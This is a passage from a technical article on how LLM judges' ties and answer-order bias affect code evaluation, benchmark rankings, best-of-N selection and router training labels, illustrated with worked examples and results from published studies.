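| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 64% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 31% | 47% | 45% | 67% |

The exact single-answer percentages are consistent with a sample of 1,011 of the 2,103 pairs. With a sample that size, a difference of one or two percentage points between the last two columns would mean little, but the differences here are larger.

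When QwQ-32B gave the two programs in a pair different scores, it was right 86% of the time. Its main weakness was that it gave so many pairs the same score. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse problem, because it gave the higher score to the faulty program more often than to the correct one.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the ties. The judge has no second program to compare, which makes small differences hard to detect, and correctness is yes-or-no, which doesn't suit a graded scale. The first reason is more convincing, because a graded scale still lets a judge that finds the bug give one program a 5 and the other a 1. A judge that sees both programs can look for where they differ and judge which is right, but one that sees only the leap-year function that omits the 400-year rule has to detect that something is missing.

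A tie in single-answer grading and a flip in pairwise grading both leave a pair undecided. Unlike a tie, a flip doesn't show up in the record unless the judge grades the pair in both orders. Pairwise grading still seems to leave fewer pairs undecided on these problems. QwQ-32B was wrong on 23% of its pairwise verdicts, so it can have flipped on at most 46% of pairs, and on that many only if it never picked the faulty program in both orders.

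Pairwise grading isn't reliably accurate on code either. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested older judges on software engineering tasks. The best pairwise method reached 65% accuracy on code translation, but even the best struggled to reach 50% on code generation. Reversing the order of the answers often changed the results.

### Would a finer scale help?

Judges that grade answers from 0 to 100 use only a few of the numbers, so they often give two answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chat answers on this scale and used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the two scores were equal 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly and could declare a tie, it did so only 3.9% of the time.

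GPT-5 could detect a difference in many of the tied pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels marked one answer as better, GPT-5 picked a winner almost every time when it compared the answers directly, and it was right on 78.5%. Ties also make it hard to pick one answer from several. Among four answers to a prompt, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time, so the choice between them has to be random.

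Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, can break many ties. Suppose a judge gives the correct leap-year function a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, and gives the faulty one a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

Wang and colleagues tested one-at-a-time grading on RewardBench, with scores from 1 to 9. When they used each model's most likely score, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better answer in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 81.9% when it scored answers without explaining first.

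With averages, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate overall on RewardBench when scoring answers one at a time (79.3%) than in any form of pairwise grading the study tried. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared answers directly. The advantage of pairwise grading therefore depends on the judge and on how the script turns the judge's output into a score.

### Reward models

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, or score, instead of text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Most reward models read one answer at a time, so swapping two answers can't change their scores or the winner. Ties are rare because the score can be any decimal value.

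*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* included two reward models in its test against developers' choices. One of them, PairRM, compares two answers together, so the other, GRM-Gemma-2B, is the clearer test of separate scoring. The table compares GRM-Gemma-2B's accuracy with that of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the paper's stronger judges.

| Judge and measure | Completions | Edits | Chat |
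|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, right in both orders | 55.6% | 38.8% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one call per pair (estimated) | 65% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consistent verdicts only | 68.1% | 54.0% | 64.5% |

The reward model scores higher than Claude only if Claude has to be right in both orders. Claude's estimated accuracy on a single call is a fairer comparison, and the reward model falls below it in all three settings, although the gap on completions is small enough to be chance with 500 pairs. GRM-Gemma-2B has only about 2 billion parameters, so a larger reward model might do better.

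Jiang and colleagues used CodeJudgeBench to test AceCodeRM, a reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs. Even the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, did little better than guessing. It averaged 55.3% accuracy across the three tasks, and the version with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.9%. GPT-4o wrote the training programs, while stronger models wrote the programs in the benchmark, so the bugs in the benchmark may have been unlike those AceCodeRM had learned to detect.

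On the easy code repairs, the smaller AceCodeRM picked the working fix in only 37% of pairs, whichever fix came first. The best language-model judges were right 99% of the time on the same repairs.

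## How does order inconsistency distort coding benchmarks?

A benchmark that uses pairwise grading combines many verdicts into one win rate. If a script always puts a model in the same slot, order inconsistency can move that win rate by tens of points. Putting each model in each slot equally often removes the advantage, but the measured gaps between models are usually too small, and the ranking can still be wrong. The distortion can be greater when a judge picks one answer from several. Benchmarks that score code only by running tests don't have this problem.

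### One model, three win rates

Suppose a model would win a share w of coding tasks against a rival if every verdict were correct. On a share q of the pairs, the slot alone decides the verdict, and the judge always picks the first slot. On the other pairs the judge is always right, and the model wins the same share w of them. The recorded win rate then depends on where the script puts the model:

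- If the model always comes first, it also wins every order-determined pair, so its win rate is (1 − q)w + q.
- If it always comes second, it loses all of those pairs, so its win rate is (1 − q)w.
- If it comes first on a random half of the tasks, it wins about half of them, so its win rate is (1 − q)w + q/2.

With w = 0.60 and q = 0.25, the three results are 70%, 45% and 57.5%.

The better model loses overall when placed second if (1 − q)w is below one half. This happens once q exceeds about 17% for a true win rate w of 60%, or about 9% for a win rate of 55%. Values this large are realistic for code, since the strongest judges in the study of developers' choices gave inconsistent verdicts on 12–28% of pairs, although those flips may not all have favored the same slot.

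If the judge favours the second slot instead, the first two results swap. In the *BayesJudge* tests on text summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 pairs, choosing the second slot both times on 273 of them and the first slot both times on 27. Most judges flip in both directions. If F and S are the shares of pairs on which the judge picks the first and second slot both times, the model scores (1 − q)w + F when it always comes first and (1 − q)w + S when it always comes second. With the same q of 25% split into F = 15% and S = 10%, the two results are 60% and 55%. The balanced result is still 57.5%, because the split between F and S doesn't affect it.

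### The cost of a smaller lead

With the order balanced, the model's lead over 50% is (1 − q)(w − 0.5). In the example, a true lead of 10 points becomes 7.5. A smaller lead is harder to tell apart from chance, so the benchmark needs more tasks. The number needed to detect a win rate p is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)², which is 24 for 60% and about 43 for 57.5%, or about 1.8 times as many tasks. For the 95% margin of error to be no larger than the lead, the benchmark needs 167 tasks instead of 92.

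The table shows how the effect grows with q when the true win rate is 60% and the judge always favours the first slot.

| q | Always first | Always second | Random order | Tasks needed, compared with no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 54% | 59% | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% | 4.1 times |

For models of similar strength, the last column is close to 1/(1 − q)².

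These figures assume one call per task in random order. If the script judges every pair in both orders and counts a flip as half a win, the expected result is still 57.5%, but it varies less because each flip adds half a win instead of a whole win or nothing. The benchmark then needs 124 tasks rather than 167, but makes 248 calls to the judge. A single call in random order is cheaper if tasks are plentiful, but good coding tasks are often scarce. Lu and colleagues report that each maintainer who wrote tasks for FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours per task.

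The lead shrinks only if the better model had the better answer in most of the pairs that flipped. Suppose instead that the 25% of pairs decided by order are evenly matched, and each model has the better answer in half of them. For a true win rate of 60% overall, the better model must then win 63.3% of the other pairs, so the balanced result is 0.75 × 63.3% + 12.5% = 60%, which matches the true rate. An even split is plausible for patches that differ only in style, but less so when one program has a bug the judge misses, because the stronger model probably wrote the better program more often than not.

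### When the ranking changes

Many benchmarks compare every model with the same baseline answers. If q is the same for every model, the scores given by the formulas above still rank the models correctly, because each formula rises with w. This holds even when a script always puts the baseline second, although every model's score is then wrong.

In practice, q is probably not constant, and if it varies, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose a judge that favours the answer shown first compares three models, K, L and M, with the same baseline.

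| Model | True win rate | q | Always first | Always second | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70% | 40% | 82% | 42% | 62% |
| L | 66% | 10% | 69.4% | 59.4% | 64.4% |
| M | 60% | 20% | 68% | 48% | 58% |

K is the best model, but it comes last when the script always puts it second, and it finishes behind L even when the order is balanced. K might write code much like the baseline's and win by avoiding small bugs that the judge often misses, while L's answers differ from the baseline's in obvious ways. Balancing moves each score towards 50% by a different amount, and K's falls the most. Putting every model first gives the correct ranking here, but only by luck. If M's q were 60%, M would score 84% when placed first and beat both K and L.

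Evidence that q depends on which models are being compared goes back to 2023. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues had two judges compare the open chatbot Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with the weaker Alpaca-13B on 80 general questions.

| Judge | Vicuna's rival | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
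| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

The last column includes changes to or from a tie. GPT-4 changed its verdict about nine times as often on the closely matched pair as on the unequal one. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won most of its comparisons with each rival when its answer came second, but fewer than half when it came first, so order alone could have moved it from the top of a three-model ranking to near the bottom. Both judges are long obsolete, and 80 questions is a small test, but the larger effect on the closely matched pair is consistent with what later studies found about close calls.

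In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 general prompts, twice in each order. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The difference varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation is probably chance, because each system was compared on so few prompts.

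Anand compares the 8.6 points with 53 win-rate improvements claimed in published papers, which had a median of 7.0 points. This comparison overstates the problem in many of those cases. Keeping a system in one slot moves its score from the balanced value by only half of the 8.6 points, and the average shift cancels if two systems both come first against the same baseline. The shift still varies between systems, however, and a standard deviation of 7.3 points would typically distort the gap between two such systems by about 5 points, which is large next to a claimed gain of 7.

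Grading each pair in both orders doesn't make small gains detectable either. Anand estimates that one judge using both orders can distinguish two systems only if they differ by at least 10.1 points on 500 prompts, or 9.8 points on 805. Adding prompts barely helps because judges also disagree about which systems are better, and that disagreement doesn't average out over prompts. The published variances imply that the threshold for one judge stays above about 9 points, however many prompts it grades. Of the 53 claimed improvements, 37 were below the one-judge threshold and 27 were below the two-judge threshold. These thresholds come from a small experiment and may not transfer to other benchmarks, including coding ones.

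Anand also used a language model to search papers that compared systems with an LLM judge, and found that only 15.9% reported controlling the order of answers. The share that did control it is probably somewhat higher, since a paper that runs an existing benchmark may balance the order without mentioning it.

No published study seems to have ranked a set of coding models once with each answer order and compared the two rankings, so we don't know how often order has changed a real coding leaderboard.

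### Picking one answer from several

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to one task and a judge picks one. A single wrong comparison can eliminate the correct answer. Suppose a judge has q = 25% and is always right on the other pairs. In balanced order, it is right on 87.5% of comparisons. If its errors are independent, a correct program beats all four faulty rivals 59% of the time, and all nine 30% of the time when there are nine.

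Errors on the same task are usually related, however, and two judges with equal accuracy on single pairs can then differ in how well they select. Imagine two judges that both score 72.5% on single pairs:

- The steady judge never flips. On 72.5% of tasks it prefers the correct program to every faulty one, and on the rest it always prefers a faulty one.
- The order-sensitive judge is right throughout on 62.5% of tasks and wrong throughout on 17.5%. On the other 20%, the slot decides every comparison.

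On single pairs, the order-sensitive judge gets half of the order-determined comparisons right, which raises its accuracy from 62.5% to 72.5%. In selection, the correct program meets several rivals, sometimes from the first slot and sometimes from the second, so it loses at least once on tasks where order determines the verdict. If one loss is enough to eliminate it, the order-sensitive judge selects correctly on only 62.5% of tasks, compared with 72.5% for the steady judge. This gap grows by half a point for each point of q, the share of comparisons determined by order.

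Jiang and colleagues tested how well judges select correct programs for CodeJudgeBench's code-generation problems. A model wrote five programs for each problem, and the judge compared each correct program with every faulty one. The correct program alternated between first and second position. The judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct program every time. The table compares these results with accuracy on single pairs.

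| Judge | Single pairs, all answers | Single pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | Best-of-N, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | Best-of-N, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-14B | 72.90% | not reported | 29.85% | 61.10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.40% | 66.02% | 37.23% | 65.22% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.89% | 66.21% | 37.54% | 73.68% |
| RM-R1 32B | 65.76% | 65.23% | 39.38% | 51.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.98% | 69.92% | 42.46% | 81.92% |

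AceReason-14B, an open Nvidia model trained on mathematics and code, matched Qwen3-14B on single pairs but scored 7 points lower when selecting among Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Jiang and colleagues say AceReason's position bias is the likely cause. This explanation fits the example of the two judges, but there is little evidence for it.

AceReason may be worse at judging Gemini's code in particular, because the best-of-N score covers only Gemini's answers, while the first column covers answers from seven models. On Claude's answers, the gap between the two judges was only 4 points. Chance could also explain much of the gap on Gemini's answers. The percentages are consistent with 325 selections, of which AceReason got 97 right and Qwen3-14B got 121, and that difference has a margin of error of about 7 points if the two judges' errors are unrelated.

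RM-R1 32B is harder to explain this way. It tended to prefer the second answer on all three of the benchmark's tasks, yet it scored highest of any open model at selecting among Gemini's answers. It did far worse on Claude's answers, where it was also less accurate than Qwen3-14B on single pairs (73% against 81%).

A gap between a judge's accuracy in the two orders can't harm selection much by itself. If a judge averages 72.5% accuracy and its errors are independent, a correct program that appears first in two comparisons and second in two others beats all four rivals 27.6% of the time when accuracy is the same in both orders, and 27.1% of the time when it differs by 14 points. Position bias lowers the score substantially only if the verdicts determined by order cluster on particular tasks. Testing that would require both judges' flip rates on the same answers.

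Other selection methods don't eliminate an answer after a single loss. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes a tournament in which the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. An answer gets one point if it wins both times, and each gets half a point if the verdict flips. The answer with the most points wins. For N answers, this takes N(N − 1) calls, or 20 for five answers, 90 for ten and 992 for 32.

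A script can pick a winner from N answers in only N − 1 calls by keeping the best answer so far and comparing it with each new one. With this method, the direction of the judge's bias matters. Suppose one of five programs is correct, the programs arrive in random order, and the current leader always goes in the first slot. The slot decides 25% of comparisons, and the judge is right on the rest. If the judge favours the first slot, the correct program wins 80% of the time, because the bias can count against it at most once, when it is first compared with the leader. If the judge favours the second slot, the bias counts against the correct program in every comparison after it becomes the leader, and it wins only 61% of the time. Both judges would score 87.5% on single pairs in balanced order.

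### How current benchmarks handle order

Arena-Hard-Auto, a widely used benchmark of 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical, has each pair of answers judged in both orders. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. The judge first writes its own solution, then states its preference on a five-point scale, so a strong preference in one order can outweigh a slight one in the other. The Bradley–Terry statistical model converts the judgments into scores. Judging both orders removes the advantage of a fixed position, but the scores can still be too close together, and models with different values of q can still swap ranks.

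*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by human votes. Visitors see two anonymous answers to a coding request, run both programs and vote. The paper also introduces an automatic version, AutoCodeArena, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4.1, on 600 prompts. The judge sees the output of each program as well as the code. The main text says that the benchmark follows Arena-Hard-Auto but doesn't specify the order of the answers. The order would matter, because this judge favoured the answer shown second on all three tasks in CodeJudgeBench.

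Showing the judge what the programs do may help it decide some close calls. When Zhuo and colleagues tested judges against 4,700 human votes, adding screenshots and other output raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.9% to 62.2%, with ties allowed, but lowered that of the open model InternVL3-78B from 57.3% to 46.8%. The results don't include flip rates, so we can't tell whether the output made verdicts more consistent.

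*WebDevJudge* (2025) tests how well models can replace the people who vote on web development leaderboards such as WebDev Arena. In an appendix experiment, the models judged each pair of websites in both orders, and any inconsistent verdict became a tie. The main experiments didn't do this, so their accuracy figures may partly reflect the order of the websites.

Teams that build their own evaluations must also choose whether to judge each pair of answers in both orders or only one. The software framework *JudgeArena* (2026) can run both orders and keep the two results separately, but it also has a cheaper single-pass mode for large comparisons. Large comparisons often include models of similar strength, and swapping the answers changes the verdict most often for such models.

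Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has no pair of answers to swap, because its language-model judge reads one patch at a time. The judge scores each patch against a written criterion, and the patch passes if the score reaches a threshold. The benchmark largely keeps the first version's mix of tests and model grading.

The judge can still make mistakes, and the scoring rule can magnify them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and version 2.0 has 43% more of these criteria. If a language model grades ten of them and wrongly fails a good patch on each one 2% of the time, about 18% of good patches score zero. One mistake is also enough to reject a good answer in best-of-N selection.

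Rankings can change for reasons unrelated to answer order. After Cognition changed the tasks and criteria between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models the company lists.

Some benchmarks use no judge. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 where the goal is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. A hidden program checks that the results match the original library's and that the new code is at least 5,000 times faster. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also score patches only by running tests.

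| Benchmark | What does the grading | Another model's answer in view | Treatment of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | LLM judge | Yes | Both orders |
| BigCodeArena | Human voters | Yes | No LLM judge |
| AutoCodeArena | LLM judge | Yes | Main text doesn't specify |
| WebDevJudge (a test of judges) | LLM judge | Yes | Both orders only in an appendix |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tests and LLM judge | No | Nothing to swap |
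| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests | No | Nothing to swap |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Tests | No | Nothing to swap |

A test suite runs each program separately, so the order of two answers can't affect the result. But METR's review showed that a patch can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge.

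## How does judge noise enter the labels that train model routers?

A router learns from examples that pair each query with the model that should answer it. If an LLM judge chooses the model by comparing two answers, the order of the answers can change the label. When the strong model's answer always appears in the same position, most of the errors caused by order favor the same model, and the router learns to call the strong model too often or too rarely. No published study seems to have isolated this effect in routing labels, for code or any other task, so estimates of its size have to rely on known flip rates and studies of other label errors.

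### From two answers to one label

The simplest router chooses between a cheap model and a strong one. To make its training data, a script runs both models on each query, has a judge grade the answers, and stores a routing label, "cheap" or "strong". Some scripts record the model whose answer the judge preferred. Others record "strong" only if the cheap model's answer wasn't good enough.

These rules give different labels when both answers are good. If both models write a correct leap-year function, the cheapest adequate model is the cheap one. A judge that has to name a winner must choose between two correct programs, and order can easily decide that choice. Such queries are common. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, ran nine models on 14,469 questions from three benchmarks, one of them for coding, and all nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions. (For the coding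 questions, they ran the programs instead of using a judge.)

Routing labels can also come from scores. In Weights & Biases' *How to train and evaluate an LLM router*, GPT-4 rates answers from a weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, from 1 to 5 on how well they match GPT-4's own answers. A script can then label a query "cheap" if the rating is high enough. GPT-4 doesn't have to pick a winner, but it compares Mixtral's answer with its own instead of checking whether the answer solves the task. A correct program could therefore lose points for taking a different approach, and a bug in both programs could go unnoticed.

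Developers accept the weaknesses of LLM-judge labels because of the price. *Meta-Router* describes labels from experts or benchmark answers as accurate but expensive, and labels from crowds or LLM judges as cheaper and easier to collect in large numbers.

### RouteLLM's labels

*RouteLLM* (2024) is an early and influential example of training routers on preference data. Its training set combined about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with 120,000 synthetic samples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). GPT-4 produced some of the added labels by judging pairs of answers, and others came from benchmarks with known answers, according to Athina AI's summary of the method. The routers learned to predict how likely the strong model was to win on each query.

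It is unclear from these accounts whether GPT-4 saw each pair in a fixed order, a random order or both orders. The training format keeps only the query, the winning model and the losing model for each comparison, so those records alone can't show whether the judge favoured one position or whether one model always occupied it.

### One thousand queries

Suppose a script labels 1,000 coding queries, and the strong model is needed on 300 of them. The judge's order-determined share q is 0.2, so on 200 queries it always picks the answer in the first slot. On the other 800 it is always right. If the 200 are a representative sample, the strong model is needed on 60 of them. The other 800 queries get 240 correct "strong" labels and 560 correct "cheap" labels, whatever the order.

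The labels for the remaining 200 then depend on the order. If the strong model always comes first, all 200 become "strong", for a total of 440 "strong" labels. If it always comes second, they all become "cheap", and the total stays at 240. In random order, about half become "strong", for a total of about 340.

Suppose the router makes the same choices on 1,000 similar queries. A call to the cheap model costs 1 unit, a call to the strong model costs 10, and the strong model's answers are always adequate.

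| How the script made the labels | "Strong" labels | Unnecessary strong calls | Inadequate answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 300 | 0 | 0 | 3,700 |
| Strong model always first | 440 | 140 | 0 | 4,960 |
| Strong model always second | 240 | 0 | 60 | 3,160 |
| Random order | 340 | 70 | 30 | 4,060 |

Putting the strong model's answer first raises the cost by 34% but doesn't worsen the answers users get, so they wouldn't complain and the team might never notice. Putting it second cuts the cost by 15%, and the team could mistake this for a success if nobody checks the 60 inadequate answers.

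The number of wrong labels is misleading here, because the order that produces the fewest also leads to the worst answers. Putting the strong model second produces 60 wrong labels, compared with 100 in random order and 140 when it comes first. Random order also doesn't bring the number of "strong" labels back to 300. Most queries don't need the strong model, so random errors create more false "strong" labels than false "cheap" ones.

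A judge that favours the second slot swaps the effects of the two fixed orders. All three judges tested in *BayesJudge* favoured the second slot, but to very different degrees. If judges differ this much on code too, switching judges could substantially change the share of "strong" labels, even if the models and their answers stayed the same.

### Where do the doubtful queries go?

The usual remedy is the swap-and-tie rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. A benchmark can count a tie as half a win, but a router has to send each query to one model, so the script needs another rule for the 200 ties.

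Labelling all the tied queries "cheap" gives the same result as always putting the strong model second, with 60 inadequate answers. Labelling them all "strong" gives the same result as always putting it first, with 140 unnecessary calls. Judging both orders identifies the doubtful queries, but the tie rule can reintroduce the error that the second call was meant to remove.

The better rule depends on how often the doubtful queries need the strong model. In the example, sending all 200 to the strong model costs 1,800 more units and prevents 60 inadequate answers, or 30 units for each one prevented. If a query is known to need the strong model, the extra cost is only 9 units. Judges flip more often when two answers are close in quality, so the doubtful queries may need the strong model less often than the rest. If only 20 of the 200 needed it, preventing each inadequate answer would cost 90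 units, and "cheap" would usually be the better label.

With code, though, two answers can look close in quality only because the judge missed a bug, as it might with the leap-year functions. Running tests on a sample of the doubtful pairs would show whether missed bugs are more common than answers that really are close.

A script could also drop the ties. In the example, that would keep the share of "strong" labels at 30%, but only because the 200 queries were a representative sample. In practice, it would remove the queries on which the choice is hardest to judge from the router's training data. The script could instead set the training target for ties halfway between the two labels, which gives the same average as random order without the extra noise of a coin toss for each query.

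### What a router learns from wrong labels

A router doesn't memorise its labels. It looks for patterns across similar queries, so some errors average out. Suppose the strong model is needed on a share p of queries of some kind, and order determines the verdict on a share q of them. With enough examples, the router's estimate approaches the share of those queries labelled "strong". If it calls the strong model whenever the estimate exceeds one half, it acts as if p had to exceed these values:

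| Order during labelling | Share labelled "strong" | Cutoff for p, q = 20% | Cutoff for p, q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model always first | (1 − q)p + q | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Strong model always second | (1 − q)p | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Random order | (1 − q)p + q/2 | 50% | 50% |

With random order, the cutoff stays at 50%, although 10% of the labels are wrong when q is 20%. A fixed order moves the cutoff, and collecting more labels won't move it back.

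Even with random order, the router needs more examples, and its estimates are too close to one half. If the team wants to call the strong model whenever p is above 70%, a router trained on random-order labels with q = 20% will call it only when p is above 75%.

Many teams choose the cutoff to fit a budget instead. This corrects the bias if q is the same for every kind of query, because the estimates still rank queries correctly by need. If q varies, a fixed answer order can change the ranking. Suppose one kind of query has p = 30% and q = 40%, and another has p = 50% and q = 10%. If the strong model always came first, the router's estimates would be 58% and 55%, so it would prioritize the queries that need the strong model less. With random order, the estimates would be 38% and 50%, which is the right ranking.

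An experiment on a different kind of routing supports the distinction between random and one-directional errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier to answer questions about messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Trained on 2,818 clean examples, it got 86.9% of test items right. Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels.

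| Corrupted labels | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10%, replaced at random | −0.2 |
| 20%, replaced at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, replaced at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, replaced with the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

At the same error rate, the structured errors did more than twice as much damage. Wrong labels that agree with one another look like a real pattern, and a judge that always favoured the strong model's slot would produce such labels. But Khan and Misri ran each condition only once. They also didn't test errors that all pointed to one arbitrary option, so some of the extra damage may have come from how plausible the wrong labels were.

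The random errors also made the classifier less confident. With clean labels, its average confidence was about 7 points above its accuracy, and with 20% random errors it was 12 points below. This fits the formula for random order, which moves estimates towards one half, although the corrupted labels also affected the step that calibrated the classifier's probabilities.

### Judged labels checked against known answers

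Judge errors can distort routing labels even when the judge never compares two answers. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models of different sizes on 51,689 queries. The second-largest model also judged the answers, scoring each one 0, 1 or 2. For each query, they labeled the cheapest model whose answer scored 2 as the right choice.

Garg and Sagtani could compare the judge's scores with the correct answers for two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine). The table shows the success rates of the smallest and largest models by each measure.

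| Benchmark | Measure | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Correct answers | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | Judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | Correct answers | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

The judge understated the benefit of the largest model by 13 points on MMLU and overstated it by 10.3 points on MedQA. On MMLU, it graded the larger model much more harshly than the smaller one. On MedQA, it graded the smaller model too harshly and the larger one too leniently. Equal errors on both models would have cancelled out in the difference between their scores.

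Some of this comes from the set-up. About 65% of the MMLU answers reached the length limit, and the judge often gave unfinished answers low scores. The figures based on correct answers also exclude responses from which a script couldn't extract a choice, and counting those as wrong would change the two errors to about 15 and 9 points.

In the study, the judge accepted at least one of the four models' programs for each of the 420 coding problems, which came from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. It accepted the largest model's programs for 98.8% of the problems in each set, compared with about 79% for the smallest model. These results rely on the judge's scores alone, so they don't show that the accepted programs were correct, and the judge model wrote some of those programs itself.

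Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers using only Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of these queries, and all three routers learned to choose it almost every time. Accuracy stayed the same when the labels were shuffled or the input features were replaced with random numbers. Garg and Sagtani concluded that the routers kept choosing the smallest model because the labels were imbalanced.

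The routers' inputs may also have been too weak. When Garg and Sagtani gave the rarer labels more weight, the router correctly identified between 9% and 55% of the queries with each label. The average was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing among four labels. Judge errors on MMLU and MedQA can't have contributed to the collapse, because the routers never trained on those queries.

However, part of the imbalance on Alpaca may be artificial. The smallest model scored 2 on 66.4% of the queries, and no model scored 2 on another 13.4%. These add up to 79.8%, close to the reported 79.3%, so the unsolved queries probably received the "smallest model" label too. If so, whenever the judge wrongly rejected all four answers, it added a training example favouring the smallest model.

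Order could make such a collapse much worse. Suppose the strong model is needed on 400 of the 1,000 queries in the earlier example instead of 300. The script would then produce 520 "strong" labels if the strong model's answer always came first, and 320 if it always came second. A router that learned only the most common label would always call the strong model in the first case and the cheap one in the second.

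### Labels from a single answer

A routing label can be unreliable even if the judge makes no mistakes, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured this variation with 200 queries from each of three benchmarks. Six models each answered every query 25 times, five times for each of five wordings. They scored the answers against known solutions, without a judge.

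The winning model for a query changed between samples on 97.0% of queries in GPQA (graduate-level science), 66.5% in DROP (reading comprehension) and 64.5% in MATH-500. With six models and 25 samples of each, one unusual answer may be enough to change the winner, so these figures are not rates of wrong labels. On 47.1% of DROP queries, the label from a single sample differed from the label based on all the samples. Even this figure may overstate the noise, because the combined label also penalised models whose results varied.

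None of the three benchmarks involves code, but the same problem would affect coding labels even if the tests were perfect. If a cheap model solves a problem on 70% of attempts, three in ten labelling runs will label it as unable to solve that problem. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't detect this, because the judge sees the same two programs both times.

Judging adds further errors. If 20% of labels would be wrong because of the particular programs the models happened to write, and the judge independently reverses 10% of all labels, 26% end up wrong. The total is less than 30% because some of the judge's reversals correct labels that would otherwise be wrong.

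### How much judge noise can routers tolerate?

Some results suggest that routers can work well even when judges disagree. In *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026), three judges separately scored the same answers from three models to 2,000 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each agreed with DeepSeek-R1 about the best model on about half of the prompts. Yet picking the model R1 rated best for each prompt achieved at least 97.4% of the highest total score possible under either of the other judges.

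The models' scores were so close that almost any choice did well, so this result is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems. Taberner-Miller's published averages let us compare R1's choices with two simpler rules.

| How to choose the model | Share of best score, GPT-4.1-mini | Share of best score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| R1's choice for each prompt | 97.5% | 97.4% |
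| Gemini 2.5 Pro every time | 98.5% | 97.9% |

Using no router and always calling Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, scored higher than R1's choices under both judges. It would also cost far more, so R1's choices could still be worthwhile if they saved enough money.

Another experiment in *ParetoBandit* shows when wrong labels do harm. Its router starts with estimates from past data and keeps learning from new scores. Taberner-Miller swapped the past scores of the best and worst models, then measured how far the router's results fell short of the best possible choices. When the router gave the reversed data heavy weight, the median shortfall was 37% larger than with no past data. When it gave them little weight, the median was unchanged, because new scores soon corrected the mistake. That correction depended on sound new scores, so the error could persist if a judge with a position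 bias supplied both the past data and the new scores.

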